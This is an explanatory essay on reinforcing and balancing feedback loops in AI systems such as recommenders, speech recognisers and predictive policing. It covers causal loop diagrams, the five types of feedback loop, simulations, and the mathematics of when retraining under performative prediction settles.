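# Reinforcing and balancing feedback in sociotechnical AI systems: how to find the loops, predict their effects and change them

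## What reinforcing and balancing loops are

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a system's output alters its later input. AI systems in use contain many of them. For example, people act on a model's output, developers collect data on those actions, and the data go into the next version of the model. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, while a balancing loop counteracts it. If a speech recogniser mishears one accent slightly more often than another at launch, a reinforcing loop can widen that gap and a balancing loop can narrow it.

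*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a general loop in which human decisions produce data, a model turns the data into outputs, and the outputs influence further human decisions, which shape the next round of data collection and modelling. In one of its cases, software that recommends property purchases can strengthen the market trends it has picked up, because it affects which areas get investment and visibility.

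### The system around the model

Loops like this run through people and offices as well as software, so studying them means looking at the whole sociotechnical system, not just the model. A sociotechnical system consists of a technology and the people, organisations and rules that make it work and that it changes. Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* traces the term to the Tavistock Institute, a British research group formed after the Second World War. A mine owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns were wiping out the gains. The miners had worked in small, stable teams whose pay depended on the weight of coal they dug. The machines needed many workers at once and broke up the teams. The Tavistock researchers concluded that the mine would recover only if its owner treated the machinery and the miners'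 social structure as one unit.

*A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) lists the parts of a sociotechnical system. In the older literature, these are technologies, human agents and institutions, meaning legal or customary social rules rather than organisations. Because AI systems can adapt by themselves, van de Poel adds artificial agents and the technical rules that regulate how these interact. For a deployed system, it is practical to look for the model, data, users, operators and the rules that bind them.

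Kudina and van de Poel's example is an algorithm that flags possible welfare fraud. Its fairness depends partly on its code, but also on whether civil servants may depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about finding fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal. Some of these rules are also links in a loop. If the agency adds successful appeals to its records, the next model can learn from the mistakes, but if nobody can appeal, a false accusation stays in the data as a confirmed case.

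### Bank interest and a thermostat

Donella Meadows's textbook *Thinking in Systems* (2008) explains both kinds of loop with everyday examples. It starts with a stock, a quantity that has built up over time, such as the water in a bath. A feedback loop exists when the level of the stock affects the flows into or out of it.

Money in a savings account is a stock and interest is a flow. The more money the account holds, the more interest the bank adds, which makes the next payment larger. This is a reinforcing loop. Meadows follows $100 for twelve years with no deposits or withdrawals. At 2 per cent a year it becomes $126.82, at 6 per cent $201.22, and at 10 per cent $313.84. In the 10 per cent account, the first year adds $10 and the twelfth about $28.50, although the interest rate stays the same. The loop also works downwards, so withdrawing half the money halves every later interest payment.

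A thermostat set to 18°C forms a balancing loop. It turns the furnace on when the room falls below 18°C and off when the room reaches that temperature. Balancing loops do not need a designer or a conscious goal. Hot coffee cools to room temperature and iced coffee warms to it, because the temperature difference between the coffee and the room drives a change that reduces the difference.

In Meadows's simulation, a heated room settles slightly below its 18°C target because heat leaks out while the furnace runs. The leak is also a balancing loop, which pulls the room towards the outside temperature. A corrective loop can therefore work as intended and still miss its target while another process pushes against it. A team has much the same problem when it cleans a data set while the live system keeps adding the same fault.

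A loop's strength, which engineers call its gain, is the size of a change after one trip round the loop relative to its original size. An extra dollar in the account is worth $1.02 after a year at 2 per cent interest and $1.10 at 10 per cent. A stronger balancing loop removes more of the original gap on each trip.

Delay is the time between a change and the return of its effect through the loop. If a developer retrains a model every quarter, fitting it again on data gathered while an earlier version was in use, an error may take three months to come back through the model. Every loop has some delay, because information about what a system has done can only affect what it does later. Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, cites research in which people ignored delays even when they knew about them.

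Most real systems have several loops acting on the same stock, and the strongest one can change over time. In Sterman's example of a new product, a reinforcing loop dominates at first, because buyers spread the product by word of mouth to more people, who also buy it. Later, fewer people are left who have not bought it, so a balancing loop dominates and growth slows. It is therefore usually more useful to label each loop as reinforcing or balancing than to label the whole system, and then to ask which loop is dominant now.

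### One AI example of each kind

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, describe a reinforcing loop in speech recognition. Earlier research found that products such as Amazon's Alexa and Google Home served native speakers much better than non-native speakers. If some of the poorly served users give up, the developer receives recordings mostly from native speakers and retrains on them, which makes the next model even less accurate for non-native speakers. The loop is hard for the developer to notice because the users who left no longer contribute data. The accent gap was observed in these products, but Pagan and colleagues present the departures and the decline that follows only as a possible mechanism and do not measure it in either product.

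A simulation of a video platform illustrates a balancing loop. Two groups of users have the same average interest in a video, 0.5 on a scale from zero to one, but the platform's initial estimate for the second group is 0.2 too low. The platform records how often people click on its recommendations and updates its estimates. After 50,000 steps, the error is close to zero. This result depends on the simulation's assumption that each new observation reflects the user's true interest. If clicks also depend on how prominently the platform displays an item, the new data can reproduce the original error.

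### Where AI loops close

Loops in AI systems close in three places: in data collection and preparation, in training and ranking, and in user interaction.

In data collection and preparation, a loop closes when a system's earlier output affects which cases enter the next data set or how people label them. Lenders learn about repayment only from applicants who got a loan, and predictive policing software receives data on crime only from places where police patrol. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds the case of annotators who hand their work to an AI model, whose answers are then used to train another model.

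Training and ranking turn records of past behaviour into scores, and a feedback loop forms when the system's own output helped produce those records. A recommender may measure how long people look at an item, for example, but people can only look at what it has shown them. Pagan and colleagues point out that this creates a loop even if nobody's interests change. A similar loop forms in a language model when its reward signal, the score that training uses to make some outputs more likely than others, is based on reactions to earlier outputs.

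User interaction changes the people themselves. News recommendations can shift a reader's opinions, which then affect what the reader clicks on next. A lender that rates a borrower as risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This is called performative prediction, where a prediction changes the outcome it predicts.

One loop can pass through all three places. In the speech example, users leave, the recordings become skewed, and retraining builds the skew into the model. The division is mainly a guide to where to look for loops. Pagan and colleagues divide loops more finely, into five kinds, according to the component that a decision affects.

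A growing data set does not by itself show that a loop exists. There is no feedback if every case is recorded regardless of what the model decided, and the model influenced neither the people nor the measurements. The speech developer's system does have feedback, because the quality of the service affects who keeps speaking to the device and therefore whose speech is recorded.

### Where the distinction comes from

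Engineers studied balancing loops first, because they wanted machines that held steady. Harold Black and others showed that negative feedback could stabilise electrical circuits whose amplification drifted, according to an IEEE overview. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked with Julian Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, meaning action that reduces the gap between the present state and a goal. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) extended the study of control to animals as well as machines.

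Reinforcing loops got less attention than balancing loops. In *The Second Cybernetics*, Maruyama (1963) complained that cybernetics had concentrated on thermostats, body temperature and automatic steering, and had neglected systems in which mutual causes amplify a deviation.

System dynamics brought reinforcing and balancing loops together. Jay Forrester developed it at MIT in the 1950s from control theory and the design of servomechanisms, which are devices that correct their own position (Sterman, 2002, *System Dynamics*). An early problem came from General Electric, where managers could not explain why employment at the company's appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell in a three-year cycle. Forrester calculated by hand how the company's hiring and layoff rules would affect employment over time, and found that they could produce the cycle even without changes in the wider economy.

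Meadows and Sterman both worked in this tradition. In Sterman's version, its central idea is that all dynamics arise from the interaction of just two types of loop, reinforcing and balancing. This is best read as a principle for building models, because outside shocks also move systems and, as Meadows notes, some systems have no feedback loops.

*Decoding the Black Box* (2025) applies Meadows's terms "reinforcing" and "balancing" to AI governance and cites regulatory feedback and periodic audits as examples of balancing loops. They are balancing loops only when someone acts on the findings, since an audit report that is filed and ignored does nothing to close the gap it measured. Meadows warns more generally that feedback can fail because the information arrives late or in the wrong place, or because the action it triggers is too weak.

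### "Positive", "negative" and "stable"

Engineers call a reinforcing loop positive feedback and a balancing loop negative feedback, but these terms do not mean good and bad. Positive feedback drives both compound interest and the growth of pests in a cornfield. Negative feedback can defeat a sensible policy. In Sterman's example, low-nicotine cigarettes lead smokers to smoke more to get the nicotine they need.

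Writers on AI do not always use "positive" and "negative" feedback in the engineering sense. Pagan and colleagues cite an article that describes a "negative" loop in which prison reduces people's access to finance and so increases reoffending. That loop amplifies, so an engineer would call it positive. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reports that the researcher Khritankov calls a feedback loop positive when a model's predictions become inputs to later predictions and over time cause concept drift, a change in the relationship that the model has learned. This usage ties "positive" to a shift in the data, but a loop that corrects an error also shifts the data. It is safest to ignore the label and check whether the loop amplifies or counteracts a change. The terms "reinforcing" and "balancing" are harder to misread.

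A reinforcing loop can be stable and a balancing loop can be unstable, and Pagan and colleagues warn that such cases are common. A stable system settles at a predictable point, while an unstable one swings back and forth or grows without bound. Reinforcing growth can level off at a limit, and if a reinforcing loop returns only half of each change, the change dies away. A balancing loop with a long delay can overshoot repeatedly, because people go on correcting after they have done enough. A stable point may also be a bad one, since it is only a state that the system reproduces each time it goes round the loop.

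### What "emergent" means

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and that no single part was designed to produce. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines it as behaviour that nobody can deduce or explain from the single components. It can still be explained by how the components interact.

In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a platform starts with 496 users in one group and 504 in another. Average interest in a particular item is 0.7 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The recommender has no information about group membership. Users who receive no recommendation leave, and a newcomer replaces each of them. The larger a group's current share of the platform, the more likely a newcomer is to come from that group, which imitates the way people join platforms where they find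 others like themselves. After 10,000 steps, the second group has shrunk from 504 users to 89, and it stays at about that level.

The system drives the second group out without any instruction to do so. The recommender only predicts interest, and the replacement rule is the same for both groups. Lower average interest causes more of the second group to leave, which reduces its share, and a smaller share brings in fewer newcomers from that group. Pagan and colleagues hesitate to call the loop positive because the groups began almost equal, so there was no initial imbalance to amplify. But the link between share and newcomers is reinforcing by the ordinary definition, because any fall in the share leads to a further fall.

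Darius and colleagues conclude that anyone who has to approve such a system cannot rely on good behaviour in its components to guarantee a good overall effect. An assessor could test this recommender's predictions, find them accurate, and still miss the disappearance of the second group. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025), which proposes an architecture for governing AI, accordingly calls for analysing the long-term behaviour that repeated feedback and adaptation produce, as well as a system's immediate effects.

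*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) goes further and calls bias an emergent property of human-machine systems rather than a defect of individual models. This fits the simulated platform, but it is too strong as a general rule. In the speech example, the model was already defective because it worked worse for non-native speakers before anyone left. The loop affects what happens to that defect afterwards. Repairing the model would close the original gap but would not by itself bring back the speakers who had left, and without their recordings the gap could reopen at the next retraining.

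## Drawing the loops and finding their sign

A causal loop diagram shows which quantities in a system affect which others. Each quantity is a variable, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A plus on the arrow means the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus means they move in opposite directions. A chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point forms a loop.

A link can be plus even when one variable falls while the other rises. *The Young Adult Sleep model*, a causal loop diagram of mental health, also counts a link as plus if a rise in the cause leaves the effect higher than it would otherwise have been. If someone watches fewer videos this week than last, their stored viewing history still gets longer, but it ends up shorter than it would have been, so the link from weekly viewing to stored history is plus. Some authors label links "s" for same and "o" for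 opposite instead. John Sterman, in The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams—Part I*, prefers plus and minus because "same direction" does not fit cases like this one, where a flow adds to a stock.

### The procedure

1. Choose the variable of concern. It should be a quantity that can rise and fall, and it needs a time period. "The share of recommendations that come from channels a viewer already knows, over three months" is easier to work with than "filter bubbles".
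2. List what the system's output changes. For a recommender, this includes what people see, what they do next, what the platform records about them and what creators decide to make.
3. Follow each change until it returns to the variable of concern. A change that never returns is an effect of the system but not part of a loop.
4. Mark each link plus or minus, imagining that everything else stays the same.
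5. Multiply the signs. Two minuses make a plus, so a loop with an even number of minus links (including none) is reinforcing, and a loop with an odd number is balancing.
6. Note the delays, especially on links that are much slower than the others.

Sterman calls counting the minus links the fast way to find a loop's sign, but warns that people easily mislabel a link or miscount. The safer method is to imagine a small change in one variable and trace its effects around the loop. The loop is reinforcing if those effects push the variable further in the same direction, and balancing if they push it in the opposite direction.

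The Open University's *causal loop diagrams* gives a simpler rule, that any loop containing both kinds of link is balancing. This rule works for loops of two links but can fail for longer ones. For example, a loop with two minus links and one plus link contains both kinds but is reinforcing.

### A video recommender, worked through

Suppose the staff of a video platform worry that it keeps showing people the same channels. The variable of concern is the familiar share, the share of a viewer's recommendations that come from channels the viewer has watched before.

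*Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of YouTube's recommender, describes one such loop. People tend to rate familiar videos more highly, so a model trained on their ratings predicts higher ratings for them, and the platform recommends more of them. Watching those videos makes their channels even more familiar.

Viewing time also feeds back into recommendations. YouTube lists what people watch, what they ignore and how long they watch among the signals its system learns from. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) tested this link with automated viewing sessions and found that differences in watch time of 3 to 60 seconds produced large and lasting shifts in later recommendations. The experiment did not control for trending videos or the time of day.

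Other paths reduce the familiar share. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation*, examined data from tens of millions of users of Kuaishou, a short-video platform. After watching many videos in one category, people were less likely to watch another from that category than one from a different category. Viewers can also object directly, and YouTube says it uses dislikes to work out what to avoid recommending.

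With these links, the diagram has at least four loops. The letters R and B stand for reinforcing and balancing.

| Loop | Path from the familiar share back to itself | Minus links | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, familiarity | Familiar share → (+) time spent on known channels → (+) ratings for those channels → (+) predicted ratings → (+) familiar share | 0 | Reinforcing |
| R2, crowding out | Familiar share → (−) number of new channels shown → (+) number of new channels the viewer comes to like → (+) predicted ratings for new channels → (−) familiar share | 2 | Reinforcing |
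| B1, fatigue | Familiar share → (+) number of similar videos watched recently → (+) fatigue → (−) time spent on known channels → (+) predicted ratings → (+) familiar share | 1 | Balancing |
| B2, rejection | Familiar share → (+) number of unwanted repeats → (+) number of dislikes → (−) predicted ratings → (+) familiar share | 1 | Balancing |

R2 is the easiest loop to get wrong. Suppose a software update raises the familiar share from 50 to 60 per cent. The viewer sees fewer new channels and finds fewer that they like. The model then has less evidence that the viewer enjoys new channels, so it predicts lower ratings for them. Known channels take more of the places, and the familiar share rises above 60 per cent. The Open University's rule would wrongly label this loop balancing because it has both plus and minus links.

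In B1, the same update leads the viewer to watch several similar videos in a row. The viewer gets tired of these and starts to skip, so the predicted ratings for known channels fall and the familiar share drops back. This loop depends on the assumption that known channels mostly offer similar videos, because Li and colleagues measured fatigue with a category of video, not a channel.

The loops also run at different speeds. Fatigue can set in within one sitting, and YouTube says its system analyses a viewer's profile in real time, so B1 may close within minutes. R2 probably takes weeks, because a viewer has to miss many new channels before the gap in the data matters. So the period chosen at the start affects which loops belong in the diagram. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), a study of TikTok viewing histories, found that people spent about half of a day's watch time on five clusters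 of similar videos, although TikTok recommended videos from about 52 clusters a day. The favourite clusters changed over six months, and a diagram drawn for a single day could easily leave out the cause.

Sterman recommends writing down the goal of every balancing loop. Here, B1 and B2 both pull the familiar share towards the amount of repetition the viewer will tolerate. That may be far more than the platform's staff want, so having two balancing loops doesn't guarantee an acceptable result. The staff also can't tell from the signs which loop will dominate. In the simulations of *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), the variety of what each person consumed fell over time with every recommender and data set tested, as long as people followed recommendations at a fixed rate.

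### Five questions for finding loops

The hardest step is listing everything that the output changes. A 2023 classification by Pagan, Baumann and colleagues is a good checklist for this. They split a decision-making system into its components and asked which ones the final decision can alter. They found five, which covered all the examples in the 24 papers they reviewed.

| Type of loop | Question to ask | Example | Place where it closes |
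| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | Does the decision change who is there to be assessed next time? | A group with low admission rates stops applying to a college | Data collection and preparation |
| Individual | Does it change what people are really like? | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | User interaction |
| Feature | Does it change what the system measures about them? | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | Training and ranking |
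| Outcome | Does it change the result that the system is trying to predict? | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | User interaction |
| ML model | Does it change which cases the model trains on? | An employer learns about the skills only of people it hired | Data collection and preparation |

The last column is only a rough guide to where to start looking, because every loop passes through people, data and a model. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes this circuit for recommenders, in which users generate data, the data train a model, and the model serves results to users. In a sampling loop, for example, applicants decide to stay away, but the effect becomes visible when the college collects its next set of applications.

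If a college publishes its admission rule, some applicants will study harder and become better qualified, which is an individual loop. Others will prepare only for the entrance test and raise their score without becoming better qualified, which is a feature loop. The difference is easy to miss because the college sees higher scores in both cases. Pagan and colleagues call loops like these adversarial, because people change their behaviour to get a better decision.

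The distinction between a quantity and the record of it can also reverse a loop's sign. In one example, an inspector has too few staff to visit every site, and incidents increase at sites that aren't inspected and decrease at sites that are. If the inspector sends staff where incidents are most common, the loop is balancing, because more incidents bring more inspections, which reduce incidents. Predictive policing software similarly sends patrols where the most crime is recorded. But more patrols in an area lead to more recorded crime there, which brings more patrols, so that loop is reinforcing. Both loops can operate in the same city at once, one through actual crime and the other through recorded crime, so a diagram with a single variable called "crime" would merge them.

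One system can contain all five types of loop. A lending decision, for example, can affect a person's ability to repay, their credit score, whether they repay this loan, the lender's training data and who applies next. Asking all five questions is therefore worthwhile even after finding a loop.

### What each type did in simulation

Pagan and colleagues simulated each type of feedback loop separately on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and one relevant video. Each user has an interest level between zero and one. The platform predicts this level from the share of past recommendations of this kind that the user clicked on. It recommends the video if the prediction is above 0.5, then records what happened and retrains. In the sampling, individual and outcome simulations, average interest is 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other.

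In the sampling loop described earlier, users who get no recommendation leave, and the less interested group falls from 504 users to 89. The remaining users also become less typical of their groups, because only people with a strong interest in the video stay.

In the individual loop, each recommendation moves a user's interest towards the video, and each round without one moves it away. Users whose interest starts above 0.5 become more interested and the others lose interest, until both groups reach extreme positions. This result depends heavily on the assumption that exposure always increases interest, whereas the fatigue that Li and colleagues observed on Kuaishou reduces it.

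In the feature loop, also described earlier, new clicks gradually remove a measurement bias against one group.

In the ML model loop, the first model has learned nothing useful and predicts 0.5 for everyone. The platform then collects data only from users to whom it recommends the video. Its predictions quickly become accurate for the more interested group but stay poor for much longer for the less interested group, because the platform seldom shows these users the video and so seldom collects data on their responses. The error for this group eventually approaches zero only because random variation in the measurements occasionally pushes one of these users above the threshold.

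The outcome loop creates an error in a model that started without one. Recommending a video raises the probability of a click by 20 per cent, and not recommending it lowers that probability by 20 per cent. Retraining treats these altered clicks as a measure of interest. After about 10,000 steps, the model overestimates one group's interest and underestimates the other's, each by about 0.2. Some users keep getting a video they do not much like because they clicked on it when the platform promoted it.

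These results help explain why Pagan and colleagues ask where a system settles before they ask about the sign of its loops. All five simulations settle, but in different states. The feature loop ends with accurate measurements, the outcome loop ends with a lasting error, and the ML model loop reaches a good state, but only after serving one group poorly for a long time. Pagan and colleagues add that the same system can amplify changes under some conditions and dampen them under others, so a single sign may not describe it.

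This order makes sense for someone assessing a system, since users have to live with the final state. The sign is still useful for repairs because it shows which links keep the system in that state, and so which ones a developer could cut or reverse. The simulations are too simple to predict what a real platform will do. They have one video and two groups, and each runs one type of loop at a time, while real systems usually combine several.

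### Mistakes that spoil a diagram

Many diagrams contain variables that cannot rise or fall, such as "the algorithm" or "retraining". The Open University suggests checking that a variable's name fits after "level of", "amount of" or "size of". "Retraining" could be replaced with "number of days between retrainings". The Systems Thinker's *Guidelines for Drawing Causal Loop Diagrams* also advises against using single events as variables and against treating time as a cause. For example, "accuracy declines with time" leaves out whatever is making accuracy decline.

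Another common mistake is to draw an arrow because two things tend to occur together. Sterman points out that ice-cream sales and murders both increase in hot weather, but banning ice cream would not prevent murders. On a video platform, people who watch for many hours may also have a high familiar share, because they have watched more channels in the past and so more of what they see counts as familiar. This pattern could appear even if familiar channels did not keep people watching.

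An experiment can separate these explanations. Ren and colleagues adjusted YouTube's predicted ratings to remove the advantage of familiar videos, then compared the adjusted system with the normal one in a live test. They report that the share of watch time spent on familiar content fell while total watch time stayed about the same. This supports the link from predicted ratings to familiar viewing and counts against the idea that people need familiar channels to keep watching. The size of the change is uncertain because the published confidence intervals for the method do not contain its estimates.

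Most links in a new diagram have not been tested by experiment. *Long drives and red tape*, which uses the method to study rural veterans' access to primary care, describes the links as what the people involved believe or assume. It helps to mark which links have experimental support and which are guesses.

Diagrams of AI systems often leave out the people who act on the output. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) describes a Chicago police list that ranked people partly by their contact with the police. Officers followed the list, met the same people again and recorded the meetings, which moved those people up the list. An arrow straight from "rank on the list" to "recorded contacts" would leave out the officers' decision to follow the list, which is one place where the city could break the loop.

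People also respond to attempts at correction. In 2012, Instagram restricted searches for content that promoted self-harm and eating disorders. According to Matias and Wright, the people promoting it adapted and became more popular. A diagram with only a minus link from "search restrictions" to "exposure to harmful content" would have led us to expect the restrictions to work. It lacks the links from the restrictions to the promoters' efforts to get round them, and from those efforts to exposure.

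The platform's own staff belong in the diagram too. In 2019 YouTube changed its recommender to reduce the spread of borderline content. YouTube reports that US watch time on such content, when recommended from channels people did not subscribe to, fell by 70 per cent that year. Staff base corrections like this on what they believe is happening, which may be wrong. Sterman (2001), in *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams—Part II*, therefore recommends separate variables for actual and perceived conditions. In his example, managers think a product is better than it is because customers do not report every defect and employees filter out bad news. A recommender team that relies on complaints makes the same mistake when users leave without complaining.

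A diagram can leave out part of a loop if its boundary is too narrow. YouTube tells creators that its algorithm follows the audience, which describes the arrow from viewers to recommendations. But it also advises creators to make their channels recognisable and to learn what their audience watches. If they follow this advice, recommendations affect which videos get made, and those videos affect later recommendations. A diagram that treats the supply of videos as fixed will leave out this loop. *Measuring the Machine* draws the system's boundary as a dotted line in its maps of property valuation software to show that influences cross it.

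A diagram should not include every variable, because people can keep only about five to nine items in mind at once. For a doubtful variable, the *Guidelines* suggest asking whether doubling or halving it would make a significant difference to the issue, and leaving it out if not. Sterman suggests drawing several small diagrams and then combining simpler versions of them.

A link's sign may seem to change with conditions. In Sterman's example, a higher price can raise a company's revenue or lower it, depending on how many customers it drives away. The solution is to draw two paths from price to revenue. A higher price increases the revenue from each item sold, which is a plus link, and usually reduces the number of items sold, which is a minus link.

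Short videos present the same difficulty. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, found that viewers' preference for videos first rises with watch time and then falls. The rising phase lasted 6.7 minutes on average in one data set and 4.9 minutes in another. They inferred preference from clicks and from how much of each video people watched, and fitted this equation:

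$$p = aC - \tfrac{1}{2}bC^2 + wCT + \epsilon$$

Here $p$ is preference, $C$ is a measure of the time spent on the current video, $T$ is a discounted total of earlier watching in the same session, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The $w$ term represents habit, because earlier watching makes current watching more attractive when $w$ is positive. The $b$ term represents satiation. Xu and colleagues found a positive $w$ in both data sets. A causal loop diagram should likewise have one plus path through habit and one minus path through satiation, instead of a single arrow with a question mark. The exact turning points may not be reliable, because an equation of this shape produces a peak whenever $a$ and $b$ are positive.

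### A fashion recommender whose bias loop does not close

In *Modeling Bias Evolution in Fashion Recommender Systems*, Goodarzi and Canbaz (2025) present a diagram with a reinforcing loop in which biased recommendations lead to biased interactions, which return to the system as data and bias the next recommendations. They turn the diagram into a simulation of 100 days and publish all 45 equations, so a reader can check whether the model contains that loop.

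It does not. The model has a stock of bias, and the amount added each day is

$$\frac{(\text{inductive bias} + \text{popularity bias}) \times 1.74}{\text{number of interactions}}$$

Inductive bias comes from developers' choices about data and design, and popularity bias favours items that are already popular. Both are constants in the equations. The number of interactions moves towards a fixed target of 26,000 whatever the system recommends. The stock of bias affects the quality of recommendations, but no path leads from quality back to the stock. The equations contain other loops, such as the balancing loop that moves interactions towards their target.

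Goodarzi and Canbaz say that bias grows exponentially at first and then more slowly. In their equations, however, the amount added each day is largest at the start, at about 0.35, and falls below 0.01 by day 100 as the number of interactions grows. In a reinforcing loop like the savings account, the additions would get larger at first.

One link also has an unexpected sign. The equations divide by user bias, so doubling it halves the skew that reaches the recommendations. Goodarzi and Canbaz report that doubling inductive bias harmed quality more than doubling user bias, and they attribute this to biased interactions returning as new data, but the model has no such return path. Because of this missing path and the unexpected sign, the comparison is weak evidence of which bias matters more in a real shop. Goodarzi and Canbaz call the model conceptual, and they plan to check the signs of its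 loops and calibrate it with records from a retailer.

Asking Pagan and colleagues' five questions would have exposed the gap early. In these equations, recommendations do not change who shops, what shoppers like, what the system records about them, what they buy or what the recommender trains on. The equations hold user bias constant and leave out wider social influences, so they exclude the individual loop by design.

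A small change to the model would close the loop. If popularity bias rose with the share of recommendations that went to popular items, more bias would lead to more clicks on those items, more popularity bias and then more bias. This loop has no minus links, so it is reinforcing. Letting dissatisfied shoppers leave would create another loop. More bias would lower quality, lower quality would reduce interactions, and fewer interactions would increase the bias added each day, because the equation divides by the number of interactions. This loop has two minus links, from bias to quality and from interactions to the bias added each day, so it is also reinforcing.

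## Predicting behaviour from sign, strength and delay

Predicting whether a system will settle requires knowing a feedback loop's strength and delay as well as its sign. Retraining is a good first example because mathematicians have worked out conditions under which it settles.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave performative prediction its mathematical form. They treat the data as something that depends on the model in use. If $\theta$ stands for the model's settings, $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears when people act on that model's predictions. A developer who retrains collects data under the current model and fits the next one to them:

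$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $t$ counts rounds of retraining, and $z$ is one case from the data that model $\theta_t$ gave rise to. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a model is on that case, $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average, and $\arg\min$ picks the settings with the lowest average loss. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it gave rise to returns the same model.

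Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if

$$\frac{\varepsilon s}{\gamma} < 1$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model's settings move by one unit. The curvature $\gamma$ describes how steeply the loss rises away from the best settings. The smoothness $s$ limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the settings change. (Perdomo and colleagues write $\beta$ for smoothness, but the next model uses that letter for feedback.)

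Retraining settles if people's response to a change in the model is weak compared with how strongly the data determine the best model. The ratio of the first to the second is an upper limit on the loop's gain. If it is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model, and ten rounds remove more than 99.9 per cent of it.

### A model with one number for the feedback

These quantities are hard to picture for a real platform. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a simpler case. A platform predicts how long a visitor will watch each video, and it displays videos with high predictions more prominently. The average watch time is then

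$$\text{outcome} = \alpha f^* + \beta f$$

The prediction in use is $f$. The stable signal $f^*$ is a property of the video that the model does not influence, such as its quality, and the positive number $\alpha$ measures how strongly this signal affects watch time. The feedback $\beta$ is how many minutes actual watch time changes when the prediction rises by one minute.

The sign of $\beta$ depends on what people do with the prediction. Prominent display makes $\beta$ positive, so the loop is reinforcing. Traffic forecasts can have a negative $\beta$, because drivers crowd onto the recommended route. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives a medical example of each sign. A hospital that predicts a patient's readmission may arrange follow-up care that prevents it, which makes $\beta$ negative. A prediction of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes $\beta$ positive.

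To retrain, the developer chooses a new prediction $a$ for each video that minimises

$$(a - \text{outcome})^2 + \delta a^2$$

The first term penalises error. The second is regularisation, a penalty on large predictions, and $\delta$ (zero or more) sets its weight. At the minimum the slope of the expression is zero, so $2(a - \text{outcome}) + 2\delta a = 0$, which gives $a = \text{outcome}/(1+\delta)$. Putting in the outcome under the current prediction $f(t)$ gives the retraining rule:

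$$f(t+1) = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f(t)}{1+\delta}$$

At a fixed point, the next prediction equals the current one. Replacing both with $f$ gives $(1+\delta)f = \alpha f^* + \beta f$, and therefore

$$f = \frac{\alpha f^*}{1+\delta-\beta}$$

Subtracting the fixed point from both sides of the rule shows that each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by $\beta/(1+\delta)$, which is the gain of the loop. Retraining settles from any starting point if $\beta$, ignoring its sign, is smaller than $1+\delta$.

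### Four loops in numbers

Suppose that $\alpha f^* = 1$, there is no regularisation and the first prediction is 0.

| Feedback $\beta$ | Loop | Predictions in rounds 1 to 5 | Long-run behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Reinforcing | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | Settles at 2 |
| 1.2 | Reinforcing | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, 7.44 | Runs away |
| −0.5 | Balancing | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, 0.69 | Settles near 0.67, with shrinking swings |
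| −1.2 | Balancing | 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59 | Swings ever wider |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the loop amplifies the video's quality by raising the prediction above 1, where it would stay without feedback. But each round adds half as much as the one before, so the growth levels off.

With $\beta = 1.2$ the formula still gives a fixed point, at −5, but retraining moves the system away from it. A system will settle at a fixed point only if the gain is below one.

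The balancing loops overshoot because retraining after a high prediction produces a low one, and vice versa. Each overshoot is half the size of the last when the loop gain is −0.5, and 20% larger than the last when it is −1.2.

### What regularisation does

Developers normally use regularisation to stop a model from fitting noise, but Hardt shows that it also weakens feedback. With a penalty of $\delta = 0.5$, the gain of the runaway loop falls to 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. The predictions are now 0.67, 1.2, 1.63, 1.97 and 2.24, and eventually settle at about 3.33. In this model, a large enough penalty makes the predictions settle however strong the feedback is.

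The prediction settles at 3.33, but actual watch time is then 1 + 1.2 × 3.33, or 5 minutes, so the model permanently underestimates watch time by a third. Only one of the five minutes comes from the video's quality. The ranking is still correct, because a video with a signal of 2 settles at 6.67, twice as high. Hardt concludes that retraining recovers the order of items by their stable signal but not the absolute numbers. If a platform needs only the order, it can also rescale all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. This works for positive feedback of any strength, from almost any starting point.

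Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90 per cent on the display ranking and 10 per cent on quality, and argues that retraining will still settle on quality eventually. The equation gives the same result, but settling can take a long time. With a gain of 0.9, the starting error takes 22 rounds to fall below a tenth of its size, which is five and a half years for a platform that retrains every quarter.

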